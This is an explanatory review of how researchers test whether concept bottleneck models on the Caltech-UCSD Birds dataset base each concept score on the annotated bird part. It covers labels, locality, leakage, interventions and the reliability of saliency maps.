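# Spatial Locality Tests of Concept Predictors: Do They Look Where the Annotated Concept Appears?

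## Concept predictors, annotators' labels and the bird dataset

Spatial locality tests check whether an image classifier's score for an attribute depends on the part of the image where that attribute is visible. The classifiers tested first score a list of human-named attributes, such as "white throat" or "black wing", and then predict the image's class from those scores. In this literature, a *concept* is one of these attributes, labelled present or absent, and the *concept predictor* is the part of the model that maps an image to one score per concept. Most of the tests use photographs of birds because one public collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), records both which attributes a bird has and where its parts are in the picture.

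### From pixels to concepts to species

The standard classifier of this family is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). Researchers in face and animal recognition built such models around 2009, before the name existed, but neural networks that predict the class directly from pixels soon overtook them in accuracy. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models* with a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one layer to k units, one for each concept, and add a training penalty that pulls each unit towards its concept's label.

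This gives two functions. The concept predictor g takes an image x and returns k scores, and the label predictor f takes those scores and returns a class, so the whole prediction is f(g(x)). The k scores are the only information f receives about the image, which is why the layer is a bottleneck. In the bird version of Koh and colleagues, g is Inception-v3 (a widely used image network), k is 112, and f is a single linear layer.

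Suppose the network receives a photograph of a white-throated sparrow, one of the 200 species in CUB. It turns the pixels into 112 raw scores, and a sigmoid function maps each score to a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose, for illustration, that "white throat" gets 0.93, "grey throat" 0.08, "cone-shaped bill" 0.81 and "black belly" 0.02. For each species, f has one weight per concept. It multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the products and picks the species with the highest total. In most versions f uses the raw scores instead of the probabilities, but the logic is the same. A high score for "white throat" would typically raise the total for the white-throated sparrow and lower it for the white-crowned sparrow, a similar bird with a grey throat.

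Researchers offer the scores as explanations because of this structure. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, point out that f is typically shallow, often a linear layer, so a person can trace a wrong label back to a wrong concept score. Koh and colleagues add a counterfactual explanation, in which a person changes one score and runs f again to see whether the predicted species changes. If lowering the "white throat" score changes the prediction to white-crowned sparrow, the model's original prediction for this photograph depended on that score.

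The same operation lets people correct the model, and researchers call this an intervention. Suppose glare on a grey throat produces a high score for "white throat". A birdwatcher who cannot name the species may still see that the throat is grey and can overwrite the score. Koh and colleagues simulated such a person by taking the right answers from the dataset. On CUB they replaced related concepts together, such as all throat colours, reasoning that someone who can see the throat can name its colour. A raw score has no natural "true" value, so they set it to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present and to the 5th if it was absent. Species accuracy rose substantially, but only after they corrected several groups of concepts. In their other application, grading arthritis from knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical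 error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Both uses assume that the score named "white throat" is related to white throats. Koh and colleagues state that the validity of an intervention depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones, and they found a case where the alignment was poor. An x-ray model trained with too little weight on the concepts made slightly larger errors after they replaced its scores with the correct values. They estimate alignment by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images, which requires labels.

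### What CUB contains

*The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* describes CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with about 60 for most species. Wah, Branson and colleagues gathered the photographs through Flickr's image search and had workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, filter and annotate them. Caltech warns on the dataset's page that the photographs overlap with ImageNet, the large collection on which researchers usually pretrain their networks, so the pretraining data may include some CUB test images.

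Every photograph has a box around the bird and two further sets of annotations, which matter more here.

Wah and colleagues took their vocabulary of 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online tool for identifying birds. The attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, bill shape and wing pattern. The belly colour group includes 15 attributes. For each photograph, a single worker marked every attribute as present or absent and gave a certainty code. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.cub*, a software library's loading script for the dataset, lists the codes as 1 for "not visible", 2 for "guessing", 3 for "probably" and 4 for "definitely".

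The other set consists of 15 part keypoints: back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail, throat, and the left and right eye, leg and wing. Five workers clicked on the parts in each photograph, and the median of their clicks became the recorded location. According to the dataset's readme file, which shiyegao has copied to GitHub under the title *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, the coordinates mark the centre of the part, and a flag of 1 or 0 records whether the part is visible. A keypoint therefore shows where the middle of a wing is, but not how far the wing extends.

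Wah and colleagues intended this pairing. They observed that an attribute such as a blue belly naturally belongs to one part, and that most attribute datasets of the time had no location information. The two records can still contradict each other. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) shows a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker marked body and tail attributes as present.

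### One set of labels per species

Koh and colleagues did not train on these raw annotations. The workers were not birding experts, only one worker labeled each photograph, and many of the options are hard to tell apart. For example, one worker would call a belly red and another would call the belly of the same species rufous, a reddish brown.

To clean the data, they first took a majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, they labeled every crow photograph as having black wings; otherwise, they labeled every one as lacking them. They then dropped each attribute that was present, after the vote, in fewer than 10 of the 200 species. This left 112 of the 312 attributes, and nearly all later work on CUB uses the same 112.

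The list from PyTorch Concepts includes at least one attribute from each of the 28 groups, but the selection is uneven. It has all four wing patterns but only one of six tail shapes ("notched") and one of fourteen eye colours ("black"). It has four of the nine bill shapes, excluding "curved", a common example in papers about these models.

The vote produces *class-level* labels, while a worker's original answers for an individual photograph are *instance-level* labels. With class-level labels, the 11,788 photographs share at most 200 different lists of concepts. For example, a photograph may show a white-throated sparrow from behind, with its throat hidden. Even if the keypoint file marks the throat as not visible and the worker entered code 1, the photograph is labelled "white throat: present" if the species is. Koh and colleagues knew that their approximation fails for hidden parts and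 where males differ from females or young birds from adults, but judged it mostly true for this dataset. They used the visibility information when simulating corrections, to avoid correcting parts that nobody could see, but not in training. Saralajew and colleagues found that the two kinds of label disagree on nearly a fifth of all image-concept pairs.

### What concept accuracy measures

Concept accuracy is the share of image-concept pairs on which the predictor agrees with the labels. For n images and k concepts, let cᵢⱼ be the label of concept j in image i (1 for present, 0 for absent), and let ĉᵢⱼ be 1 if the predictor's probability for that concept is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Then

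concept accuracy = (1 / nk) · Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ĉᵢⱼ = cᵢⱼ]

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

On CUB, Koh and colleagues report an average concept error of about 3%, or about 97% accuracy. But only about one in ten labels is "present" on average, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about 90% of the time. To counter this imbalance, Koh and colleagues gave the rarer positive labels more weight in training. The predictors do reproduce the labels well, with an F1 score of 0.92 on a measure that does not reward correct "absent" answers.

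The formula uses only a table of predicted ones and zeros and a table of labels. It does not use pixel coordinates, keypoints, visibility flags or any region of the image. If one predictor computes "white throat" from the throat and another computes it from the stripes on the crown, both make the same predictions and get the same accuracy as long as the two features occur together in the test photographs. Training does not separate them either, because the concept penalty also compares only scores with labels. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that models relying on spurious correlations can still reach high concept accuracy if the validation images are skewed. They also ran an experiment with changed backgrounds, which tests one such correlation.

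### The models that the tests compare

The CBMs in the tests differ first in whether f and g are trained together or separately. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training them on CUB.

| Training | What f learns from | Does the species error also adjust g? | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | the concept labels | no | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | the scores of a finished g | no | 24.3% | 3.4% |
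| Joint | the scores of g while g is still changing | yes | 19.9% | 3.1% |

An ordinary network without concepts had a species error of 17.5%, so joint training closes most of the gap. Joint training minimises the species loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses, where the researcher chooses λ (0.01 for CUB). As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary classifier whose middle layer merely has concept names attached. The third column is the important one for locality. In sequential training, g learns only from the concept labels. In joint training, anything that helps to tell species apart can also change the concept scores, which is one cause of *concept leakage*, meaning class information in the scores beyond what the named concepts express.

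A concept embedding model (CEM) passes more information through the bottleneck than concept probabilities alone. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) designed it in *Concept Embedding Models* to keep species accuracy high when there are too few concepts to determine the class. For each concept, the network produces a "present" vector and an "absent" vector, and computes a probability p from the two. It then blends them by adding p times the "present" vector to (1 − p) times the "absent" vector, and f receives the blends of all concepts together. If a concept predicted at 0.1 is actually present, a person can correct it by setting p to 1, which replaces the blend with the "present" vector. Training prepares the model for such corrections by giving a random selection of concepts their correct values. With vectors of length 16, which Saralajew and colleagues used, 112 concepts give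 f 1,792 numbers instead of 112. A person who inspects a CEM sees only the 112 probabilities, and the locality tests on CEMs mostly examine those too.

Probabilistic CBMs (ProbCBMs), which Eunji Kim and colleagues introduced in 2023, also represent concepts by vectors. For each concept, they predict a probability distribution over vectors instead of a single vector. A wide distribution means the model is uncertain, as it might be about the color of a bird's throat in deep shade.

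The last type differs in what the concept predictor can take in. In a convolutional network, the kind behind most of these models, the first layer computes each feature from a small square of neighbouring pixels. Each later layer combines neighbouring features from the layer before, so its features depend on a larger area of the image. The area that can influence a feature is called its *receptive field*. Saralajew and colleagues note that in ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two common choices for g, the receptive field covers most or all of the image. A feature at the throat's position in the network's internal grid can therefore carry information about the tail or the branch behind the bird.

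BagNet, which Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge introduced in 2019, keeps the receptive field small throughout the network. Saralajew and colleagues used versions with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels a side on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the image. Their concept predictor scores every patch for every concept and keeps the highest value for each concept, so they can trace each concept score to the patch that produced it. The design limits how much of the image a score can draw on, but it doesn't prevent the highest value for "white throat" from coming from a patch on the crown.

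## When a concept has a place in the image, and when using other evidence is a fault

Most people would expect a score for "white tail" to come from the tail. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) write that a concept should depend on the relevant part of the input, so a wing concept should correspond to the wing. They add this to three aims from Koh and colleagues: people should be able to see which concepts matter for the class, predict the class from the concepts alone, and correct the scores. None of those three aims concerns where the evidence is in the image, so a model could meet them all and still compute "white tail" from the bird's head. Whether that is a fault depends on what "the relevant part" means and how people want to use the score.

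### What makes a region the concept's own

Raman and colleagues define the *local region* of concept j in image x, written Lⱼ(x), as a minimal set of features, here pixels, that is enough to predict the concept fully. The region can differ from image to image, as it must for birds, whose tails can appear anywhere in the frame. A predictor respects *locality* if its score for concept j depends only on the pixels in Lⱼ(x). Their example is "red fruit", which one can predict from the foreground pixels without using the background.

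Suppose that belly colour and tail colour vary independently in a collection of bird photographs. Only the tail's pixels then show whether "white tail" is true, so the tail is the local region under the definition. Now suppose instead that every bird has either both a white belly and a white tail or neither. The belly's pixels then predict perfectly whether the tail is white, so the belly also qualifies as a local region for "white tail", and the definition gives no reason to prefer the tail.

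CUB with class-level labels is close to the collection in which belly and tail always match, because all photographs of a species share the same 112 labels. As Saralajew and colleagues point out, a model that recognises the species can therefore infer every concept and reach 100% concept accuracy. If the head is enough to identify the species, it is also enough to predict tail colour, leg colour and every other concept. Requiring a local region to be "minimal" is also a problem, because a few white pixels in the middle of a tail may be enough to determine its colour, and most of the tail would then fall outside its own local region.

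Whether "white tail" is true depends, by definition, on the colour of the tail and not the belly. Painting the tail black would make the concept false, but painting the belly black would not, however well belly colour predicted tail colour before. Raman and colleagues rely on this idea when they write that features outside the local region have no effect on whether the concept is really present. But this criterion is different from prediction, and photographs alone can't supply it, because they only record which colours occur together.

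Experimenters therefore take a concept's region from annotations, and in practice it is the part mentioned in the concept's name. Raman and colleagues use part keypoints on CUB and object boxes on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They also built synthetic images in which each position holds a square or a triangle, chosen independently of the other positions, so the only evidence for a concept is at the position it refers to. Saralajew and colleagues match CUB's concepts to keypoints by name, in 17 groups, with every "bill" attribute assigned to the beak keypoint and every "nape" attribute to the nape keypoint.

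### Attributes that do not fit one part

A concept's name is enough to locate something like throat colour, but not size or overall shape, which have no keypoint. Raman and colleagues list four "misconceptions" about locality, one of which is that global concepts like these make the idea pointless. They answer that the local region of a global concept is the entire image, so every predictor trivially respects its locality, and they leave these concepts aside as uninformative. Saralajew and colleagues also drop size, shape and primary colour from their localisation test.

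That is reasonable for a test built on keypoints, but "the entire image" seems too broad. The pavement behind a sparrow is not part of its shape, so a shape score that depended on the pavement would be as suspect as a tail score that depended on the belly. Size is different, because a person judging a bird's size may well look at the leaf beside it.

Some colour attributes cover several parts. Saralajew and colleagues map "underparts" to the belly and the breast, "upperparts" to the back and the crown, and the colour of the tail's underside to both the tail and the belly. If a test accepts either keypoint, the score for the tail's underside passes even if it uses only the belly. A region can also be too small for the attribute. When they shrank the patches available to their concept predictor from 33 pixels a side to 9, concept accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. They attribute the drop to shapes,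 patterns and multi-part colours that do not fit into a tiny patch, and conclude that locality is "not an unqualified virtue".

Wings, legs and eyes come in pairs, so the evidence for a concept may appear twice in the image. If a test covers the left wing of a bird with spread wings, a perfect detector of "black wing" can still use the right one, so its score should not fall. A test that requires a drop would wrongly fail this detector. For paired parts, Saralajew and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest visible keypoint instead of to the midpoint between the two, which could easily lie on the bird's back.

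Hidden parts are the most awkward case. If a branch covers the tail, no pixel shows the tail's colour, so the correct answer is "can't tell". But the labels allow only "present" and "absent", and the class-level label may well be "present". Training then rewards the predictor for using evidence from elsewhere in the image. Raman and colleagues suggest that this may be why their predictors appear to infer tail colour from the chest.

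Saralajew and colleagues avoid the problem in their localisation test by using only photographs in which the keypoint is visible and the worker rated their certainty as "probably" or higher. Their figures also suggest that hidden parts are not the main reason class-level and instance-level labels disagree. In about 65% of the disagreements, the worker marked an attribute as present and the species label was "absent". A hidden part would typically cause the reverse, so hidden parts account for at most about a third of the disagreements.

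### Four properties that can come apart

Suppose a predictor of "white tail" is given a photograph in which the tail is plainly visible. Researchers have tested for four properties in such cases, and different experiments detect different ones.

- The score agrees with the label.
- The score stays the same when someone changes anything outside the tail.
- The score changes when someone changes the tail, and in the right direction: a white tail repainted black should lower it.
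- A map of where in the image the score comes from has its peak on the tail.

A predictor is local if its score stays the same when the image changes outside the tail. *Grounding* also requires that the evidence a person would use drives the score, so the score must respond to changes in the tail. The table compares four imaginary predictors, assuming that belly and tail colour agree in nearly all the photographs.

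| Predictor of "white tail" | Agrees with class-level labels | Ignores changes outside the tail | Responds to changes in the tail | Peaks on the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "absent" | Often, since most labels are "absent" | Yes | No | No peak anywhere |
| Recognises the species from the head and looks up the tail | Yes, up to 100% | No | No | No, on the head |
| Takes the colour of the belly | Yes, while belly and tail agree | No | No | No, on the belly |
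| Finds the tail and takes its colour | Mostly, but not for hidden tails or atypical birds | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The constant predictor shows why a test of outside changes is not enough alone. It passes perfectly and has learned nothing about tails.

Agreement with the labels can even rank the worse predictor higher. The species recogniser may get every label right, while the true tail detector is marked wrong whenever a bird's tail is hidden or differs from what is usual for its species. Saralajew and colleagues estimate that a predictor that followed the evidence in each photograph would agree with class-level labels on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. This estimate treats a single worker's answers as the truth, so a perfect detector might do somewhat better, but 82% is far below the roughly 95% that ordinary CBMs reach.

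The head-based and belly-based predictors have the same entries for all three spatial properties. One way to tell them apart is to cover the head and then the belly, to see which part each predictor responds to. Birds with a white belly and a dark tail would also separate them, because the belly-based predictor gets those birds wrong and the head-based one doesn't.

A peak in an image map is weaker evidence than it seems, because designers can train the map directly. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) describes a model that computes an attention map, or weights over image positions, for each of 12 bird parts. When training did not align the maps with keypoints, they pointed to the right part 8.0% of the time. With the full set of keypoint annotations, they did so 70.4% of the time. But in a network with a large receptive field, the map can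 peak on the tail while the score depends on the head.

### Leakage and spurious correlation are different faults

Raman and colleagues list it as a misconception to treat all of this as concept leakage, or as just another case of neural networks exploiting spurious correlations.

Leakage concerns how much information a score carries, wherever in the image it comes from. Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure two kinds: extra information about the class and extra information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, expresses both with mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces one's uncertainty about B. Let Cᵢ be the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ the model's representation of it, and Y the class. Then

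class information leaks if I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

information about another concept j leaks if I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)

Margeloiu and colleagues found a clear case in knee x-rays, using models that graded arthritis from a single concept. Depending on the concept, the typical error was between 0.44 and 0.50 for a jointly trained model and between 0.59 and 0.80 for a model given the concept's true value. The jointly trained model's concept score must therefore have carried information about the grade that the concept itself does not contain. This conclusion does not require knowing where in the x-ray the information came from.

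Leakage and locality violations can occur separately. Suppose a predictor outputs exactly 1 for a white tail and 0 otherwise, and always matches the label, but computes its answer from the belly. It violates locality but leaks nothing, because its output carries no more information than the label. Suppose another predictor uses only the tail, but scores one species' tail shape 0.93 and another's 0.88. It respects locality, but the difference in scores leaks the species.

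Raman and colleagues observed part of this separation in their synthetic images. Networks of every depth showed almost no leakage on two existing measures of impurity, which test whether concept scores reveal other concepts. But the same networks differed widely in how strongly they responded to changes outside the concept's region. A proposed remedy for leakage, a direct connection from the image to the class, did not make the deeper networks local either. These results come from small networks and simple shapes, but they are enough to show that a low leakage score does not guarantee locality.

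An earlier workshop paper, *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Obey Locality?* (Raman, 2023), makes a related distinction between spatial and semantic locality. A concept is spatially local if it depends on a fixed subset of the input features, and semantically local if its value correlates with only a fixed subset of the other concepts. A "white tail" score violates spatial locality if it is computed from the bird's head. It violates semantic locality if it changes with bill shape even though "white tail" actually correlates only with "white belly".

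A spurious correlation holds in the training data but breaks down elsewhere. Raman and colleagues distinguish it from failed locality mainly by its consequences. Spurious correlations can make a model generalise poorly, whereas failed locality can make its scores poor explanations. If white bellies and white tails went together in every bird alive, a predictor that used the belly to detect a white tail would generalise perfectly, but its score would still be a poor guide to what the model had found on the tail. A predictor might also rely on a spurious cue inside the right region, for example by mistaking glare on a grey tail for white feathers because the training photographs had no glare.

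They add an experimental reason. The shapes in their synthetic images are independent, so there is no correlation to exploit, yet the predictors still responded to changes elsewhere. But they found those changes by searching for the most damaging ones, which can produce images that nobody would meet in practice. The experiment therefore shows that outside pixels can change the score, but not whether the predictor normally uses them as evidence.

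### From the wrong evidence to a wrong explanation and a bad correction

Raman and colleagues argue that a concept predictor which ignores locality cannot support trustworthy explanations. Their reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person takes the "white tail" score as a finding about the tail in this photograph.
2. The predictor computes the score from something else, such as the head.
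3. So when the person concludes that the model chose the species partly because the tail is white, they describe a step that the model never took.

Dropping the first premise and telling users what the score really tracks would avoid misleading them, but they would not learn much from the explanation. If a birdwatcher knows that "white tail" means "has the head of a white-tailed species", the explanation of the species does little more than restate the species.

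Saralajew and colleagues extend the argument to human correction:

4. The label predictor f learned what a high "white tail" score means from the model's own scores, which followed the head.
5. The person looks at the tail and overwrites the score with a judgement about the tail.
6. So f treats a fact about the tail as if it were evidence from the head, and the change in its prediction does not reflect what the person saw.

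Suppose 70% of the photographs of a species show a white tail and the rest show young birds with grey tails. If the white-tail score depended on the tail, it would be high in 70% of the photographs, and f would learn to give it moderate weight. If it depended on the head instead, it would be high in almost all of them, and f would probably learn a larger weight. A person who then entered "not white" for a young bird's tail would lower the total for the correct species by more than a grey tail justifies.

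So far, this harm is supported only by argument. Saralajew and colleagues state that their audit did not evaluate corrections, only whether the evidence a person would inspect drives the scores, which is the precondition for corrections.

The premise about how f learned also doesn't hold for every model. An independently trained f learns without the predictor's scores, so a corrected value has the same meaning as the values in training. Class-level labels still cause some trouble, because an f trained only on each species' standard list of concepts has no training examples of, say, a grey-tailed individual of a white-tailed species.

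### Is it always wrong to use other evidence?

It seems unfair to fault a network for inferring a hidden part from what is visible, since people do this all the time. A birdwatcher who sees the head of a familiar species above a fence can tell you the colour of its tail.

The birdwatcher, though, can tell you they are guessing, whereas a score of 0.93 looks the same whether or not the tail was in view. The inference is also circular in a CBM, because the model is supposed to work out the species partly from the tail, and here it works out the tail from the species. The objection still has some force against tests that hide the part. A predictor might use the tail when it is visible and fall back on the belly when it isn't, which is roughly what a sensible person does. If an experimenter covers the tail and the score barely moves, this predictor looks the same as one that never uses the tail.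 Repainting the tail in another colour would distinguish them.

Another objection is that correlated evidence is often good evidence. If bellies predict tails, a predictor that uses both will make fewer mistakes on blurred or badly lit tails. Raman and colleagues treat the view that this is "a benefit, not a drawback" as another misconception. They reply that such a predictor blurs the separation between concepts and labels and becomes less robust to changes elsewhere in the image.

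The strength of the reply depends on the user's purpose. Someone who only wants the species name loses nothing as long as the correlation holds, but a user who wants to check or correct the model needs the concept score most for birds that break the pattern, and the other evidence is wrong for those birds. Margeloiu and colleagues are critical of CBMs but accept that, if the concepts are predicted correctly, one can still learn which of them matter by changing their values and seeing how the predicted class responds.

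Espinosa Zarlenga makes the most developed objection, arguing that some leakage is necessary. A concept list is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image adds almost nothing about the class, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Real lists rarely meet this condition. A model that has to recognise reptiles without a concept for scales must get the missing information some other way or be inaccurate.

He calls leakage benign when each concept's representation splits into a component for the concept, C̄ᵢ, and a residual, Rᵢ, that meet two conditions. First, the residuals together hold the class information that the concepts lack, so I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Second, what concept i contributes to the class is in C̄ᵢ, the component that a person overwrites. He calls the second condition "localization", but it refers to a place in the model's representation, not in the image.

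He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 concepts. An independently trained CBM reached 47.6% species accuracy. A hybrid model with 500 extra unlabelled units reached 73.3% and predicted the concepts about equally well. The hybrid was trained with a penalty on species errors made when all concepts were set to their true values. For a given species, the two models had an average of 4.3 concepts in common among their five largest weights, about as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random seeds. Without the penalty, the overlap fell to 2.0. By this measure, the leaky hybrid uses its concepts much as the non-leaky independent CBM does.

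This is a good argument for giving f information beyond the concepts, but it doesn't justify computing "white tail" from the belly. Both of his conditions refer only to classes, concept values and representations, so a component that reproduces the "white tail" label from the head satisfies them just as well as one that reproduces it from the tail. Saralajew and colleagues accept his view that leakage can be benign, but ask researchers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

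His results weaken the argument about correction. Several leaky models, including CEMs, became more accurate as he corrected more concepts. Others, such as large hybrids trained without the penalty, hardly improved, but adding the penalty fixed this. Correction works because f receives true concept values during training and so learns how they relate to the class, whatever evidence the predictor uses.

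In one experiment he dropped the concept loss and instead overwrote 22 units of an ordinary network with true concept values during training. The finished network responded well to corrections. So a model can respond well to corrections even if its scores were never trained to match the concepts, let alone to depend on the right part of the image.

However, all these corrections were simulated, and on CUB the simulated person enters the species' class-level values, which are the same values a head-based predictor is trained to reproduce. The experiments don't test what happens when a birdwatcher looks at an unusual tail and enters what they see.

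## Saliency maps of single concepts

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much it contributes to one output of a network. In a concept bottleneck model, that output can be a single concept score, so one photograph can yield a map for "white tail" and another for "black bill". Making the maps requires only the trained model and the photograph, without keypoints or edited images.

### How a map divides up one score

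The simplest map uses the gradient. For each pixel, it shows how fast the score would rise if that pixel became very slightly brighter.

Gradients don't show which inputs produced a score that has levelled off. An imaginary "white tail" predictor receives only two numbers, the brightness t of the tail and the brightness b of the belly, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Its score is t + 3b, with a ceiling of 1. In a photograph with t = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the sum is 2, so the score is 1 and a slight change to either brightness doesn't alter it. Both gradients are therefore 0, even though the score would fall to 0 if both parts were black.

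Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a *baseline*, an image meant to contain no signal, such as an all-black one. It fades gradually from the baseline x′ to the photograph x and averages the slope along the way. For pixel i and the score gⱼ of concept j,

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂gⱼ/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

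where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. With a black baseline, the blended image in the example has t = b = 0.5α, so t + 3b = 2α. The score climbs until α reaches 0.5 and is flat after that. During the climb, the slope is 1 for the tail and 3 for the belly, so the averages over the whole path are 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each by 0.5, the distance from the baseline, gives 0.25 for the tail and 0.75 for the belly.

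The attributions add up to 1, the difference between the photograph's score and the black image's score. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In practice, a sum over 20 to 300 steps approximates the integral, and they recommend checking that the total still matches the difference in scores.

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) proposed a different method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It needs no baseline image and passes the score backwards through the network:

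1. Give the concept's output unit a relevance equal to its score.
2. For each unit i in the layer below, multiply its activation by the weight of its connection to unit j. This is its contribution, zᵢⱼ.
3. Divide j's relevance among the units below in proportion to their contributions: Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ.
4. Add up what each unit receives from all the units above it, then repeat from step 2 one layer down until the relevance reaches the pixels.

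If a unit has relevance 0.9 and its three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1, they receive 0.9, 0.45 and −0.45, which add up to 0.9. This rule, LRP-0, gives very large values when the contributions nearly cancel, so the LRP-ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator. The α1β0 rule passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions, so the same three inputs would get 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Bach and colleagues define LRP as a set of constraints, mainly that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and they acknowledge that algorithms with different results can satisfy them.

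### What the maps of bird concepts covered

Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for two CBMs trained on CUB, one jointly and one independently. They used integrated gradients, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a photograph. For wing pattern, they made separate maps for "solid", "spotted" and "striped" and also averaged the three. In both models, the maps covered the whole bird instead of just the wing. For leg colour, none of the three methods highlighted the leg. They report that the maps for bill shape also focused on areas outside the concept.

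They conclude that concepts "do not correspond to anything semantically meaningful in input space". That is a broad claim for their evidence, seven figures covering three of CUB's 28 attribute groups. All the maps come from training photographs on which both models predicted the concepts correctly. They judged the maps by eye, did not state how many photographs they examined, and did not score any map against the location of the part. They also trained models on knee x-rays but show no x-ray maps. They suspect that existing saliency methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks.

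Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation*, repeated the exercise with LRP. They trained an independent model, a sequential model and two joint models, one with a sigmoid between g and f and one without. The independent and sequential models share a concept predictor, so there are three predictors to compare. All three use VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and their concept accuracy ranges from 94.9% to 96.9%. The paper shows 60 maps, covering five concepts in each of four photographs for each predictor.

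Most of these maps also covered the whole bird, and the most relevant spot was often the eye. Concepts with similar scores often had similar maps. For a Bewick's wren, "brown crown" scored 0.9973 and "pointed wings" 0.9980, and the two maps looked alike. Sometimes the map of a concept predicted as absent was close to that of a concept predicted as present, but with positive and negative areas swapped.

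A few maps did highlight the correct part, such as the one for the dagger-shaped bill of an elegant tern. But the same model's maps for other concepts highlighted the same features of that bird, so Furby and colleagues warn that anyone who saw only the bill map could be misled. They also found a photograph of a Le Conte's sparrow in which the bill isn't visible, yet the predictors correctly gave "bill shorter than head" as present. Even without a map, this shows that the evidence must have come from elsewhere in the photograph.

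They partly blame class-level labels, an explanation they tested in a later experiment with other datasets.

### From concepts to species

Both groups also traced the second half of the model, f, which predicts the species from the concept scores. Saliency methods are more reliable here because f is linear, so LRP only has to multiply each concept's score by its weight and express the result as a share of the species' total.

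Furby and colleagues found that only concepts predicted as present had positive relevance in the independent model and the joint model with a sigmoid. In the other two models, absent concepts often counted for the species and present ones against it, but they do not establish why.

They propose reporting each concept's percentage share so that a person knows which scores to check first. Their figures show that this needs care. For the independent model's prediction on a Baltimore oriole, the text lists white upperparts (6.04%) and a yellow primary colour (5.83%) as the largest contributors. The appendix table for what appears to be the same prediction gives both 0% and puts yellow underparts (6.93%) first. Both versions count 38 contributing concepts.

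Margeloiu and colleagues compared the importance of concepts across models. Their reference was a model that receives the true concept values. They measured how well the other models' maps matched the reference maps using R², which is 1 for a perfect match. The sequential model reached 0.47 and the joint model 0.24. This suggests that the joint model uses its concepts differently from the reference model, but it does not show where in the photograph the scores come from.

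### Would a scrambled network give the same map?

A bird-shaped map shows that a predictor uses the wrong evidence only if the map reflects that particular predictor. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether maps meet this condition for ordinary image classifiers. They replaced the learned weights of an Inception-v3 network, the architecture that Koh and colleagues later used for birds, with random ones. They started with the layers nearest the output and worked back toward the input, redrawing the maps at each stage.

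Plain gradient maps changed when layers were given random weights, as they should. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the outline of a junco in a photograph was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, but the signs of the pixels, which show whether each one counted for or against the class, became unrelated to those in the original map almost immediately.

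Their explanation is that integrated gradients multiply slopes by pixel values, so the shapes in the photograph remain visible even if the slopes are random. An edge detector, which uses no trained model, produces similar pictures. Judging the maps by eye is therefore risky. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), reviewing these results, notes that some similarity measures detected a change even though the two maps looked much the same.

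This weakens Margeloiu and colleagues' wing-pattern result, because a network with scrambled upper layers could also produce an integrated-gradients map that covers the bird. Their leg-colour result is safer, because plain gradients did not highlight the leg either.

The randomisation check is still in use. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a necessary condition for any explanation method, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a newer type of network. But other work has made failures harder to interpret. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show that a method can do well on the check just by producing noisy maps, because two noisy maps never look alike. They also blurred patches of the image and measured how the output changed. LRP and Guided Backpropagation, which do badly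 on the check, predicted these changes much better than plain or integrated gradients did. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a mathematical explanation of how methods can do badly on the check but predict such changes well.

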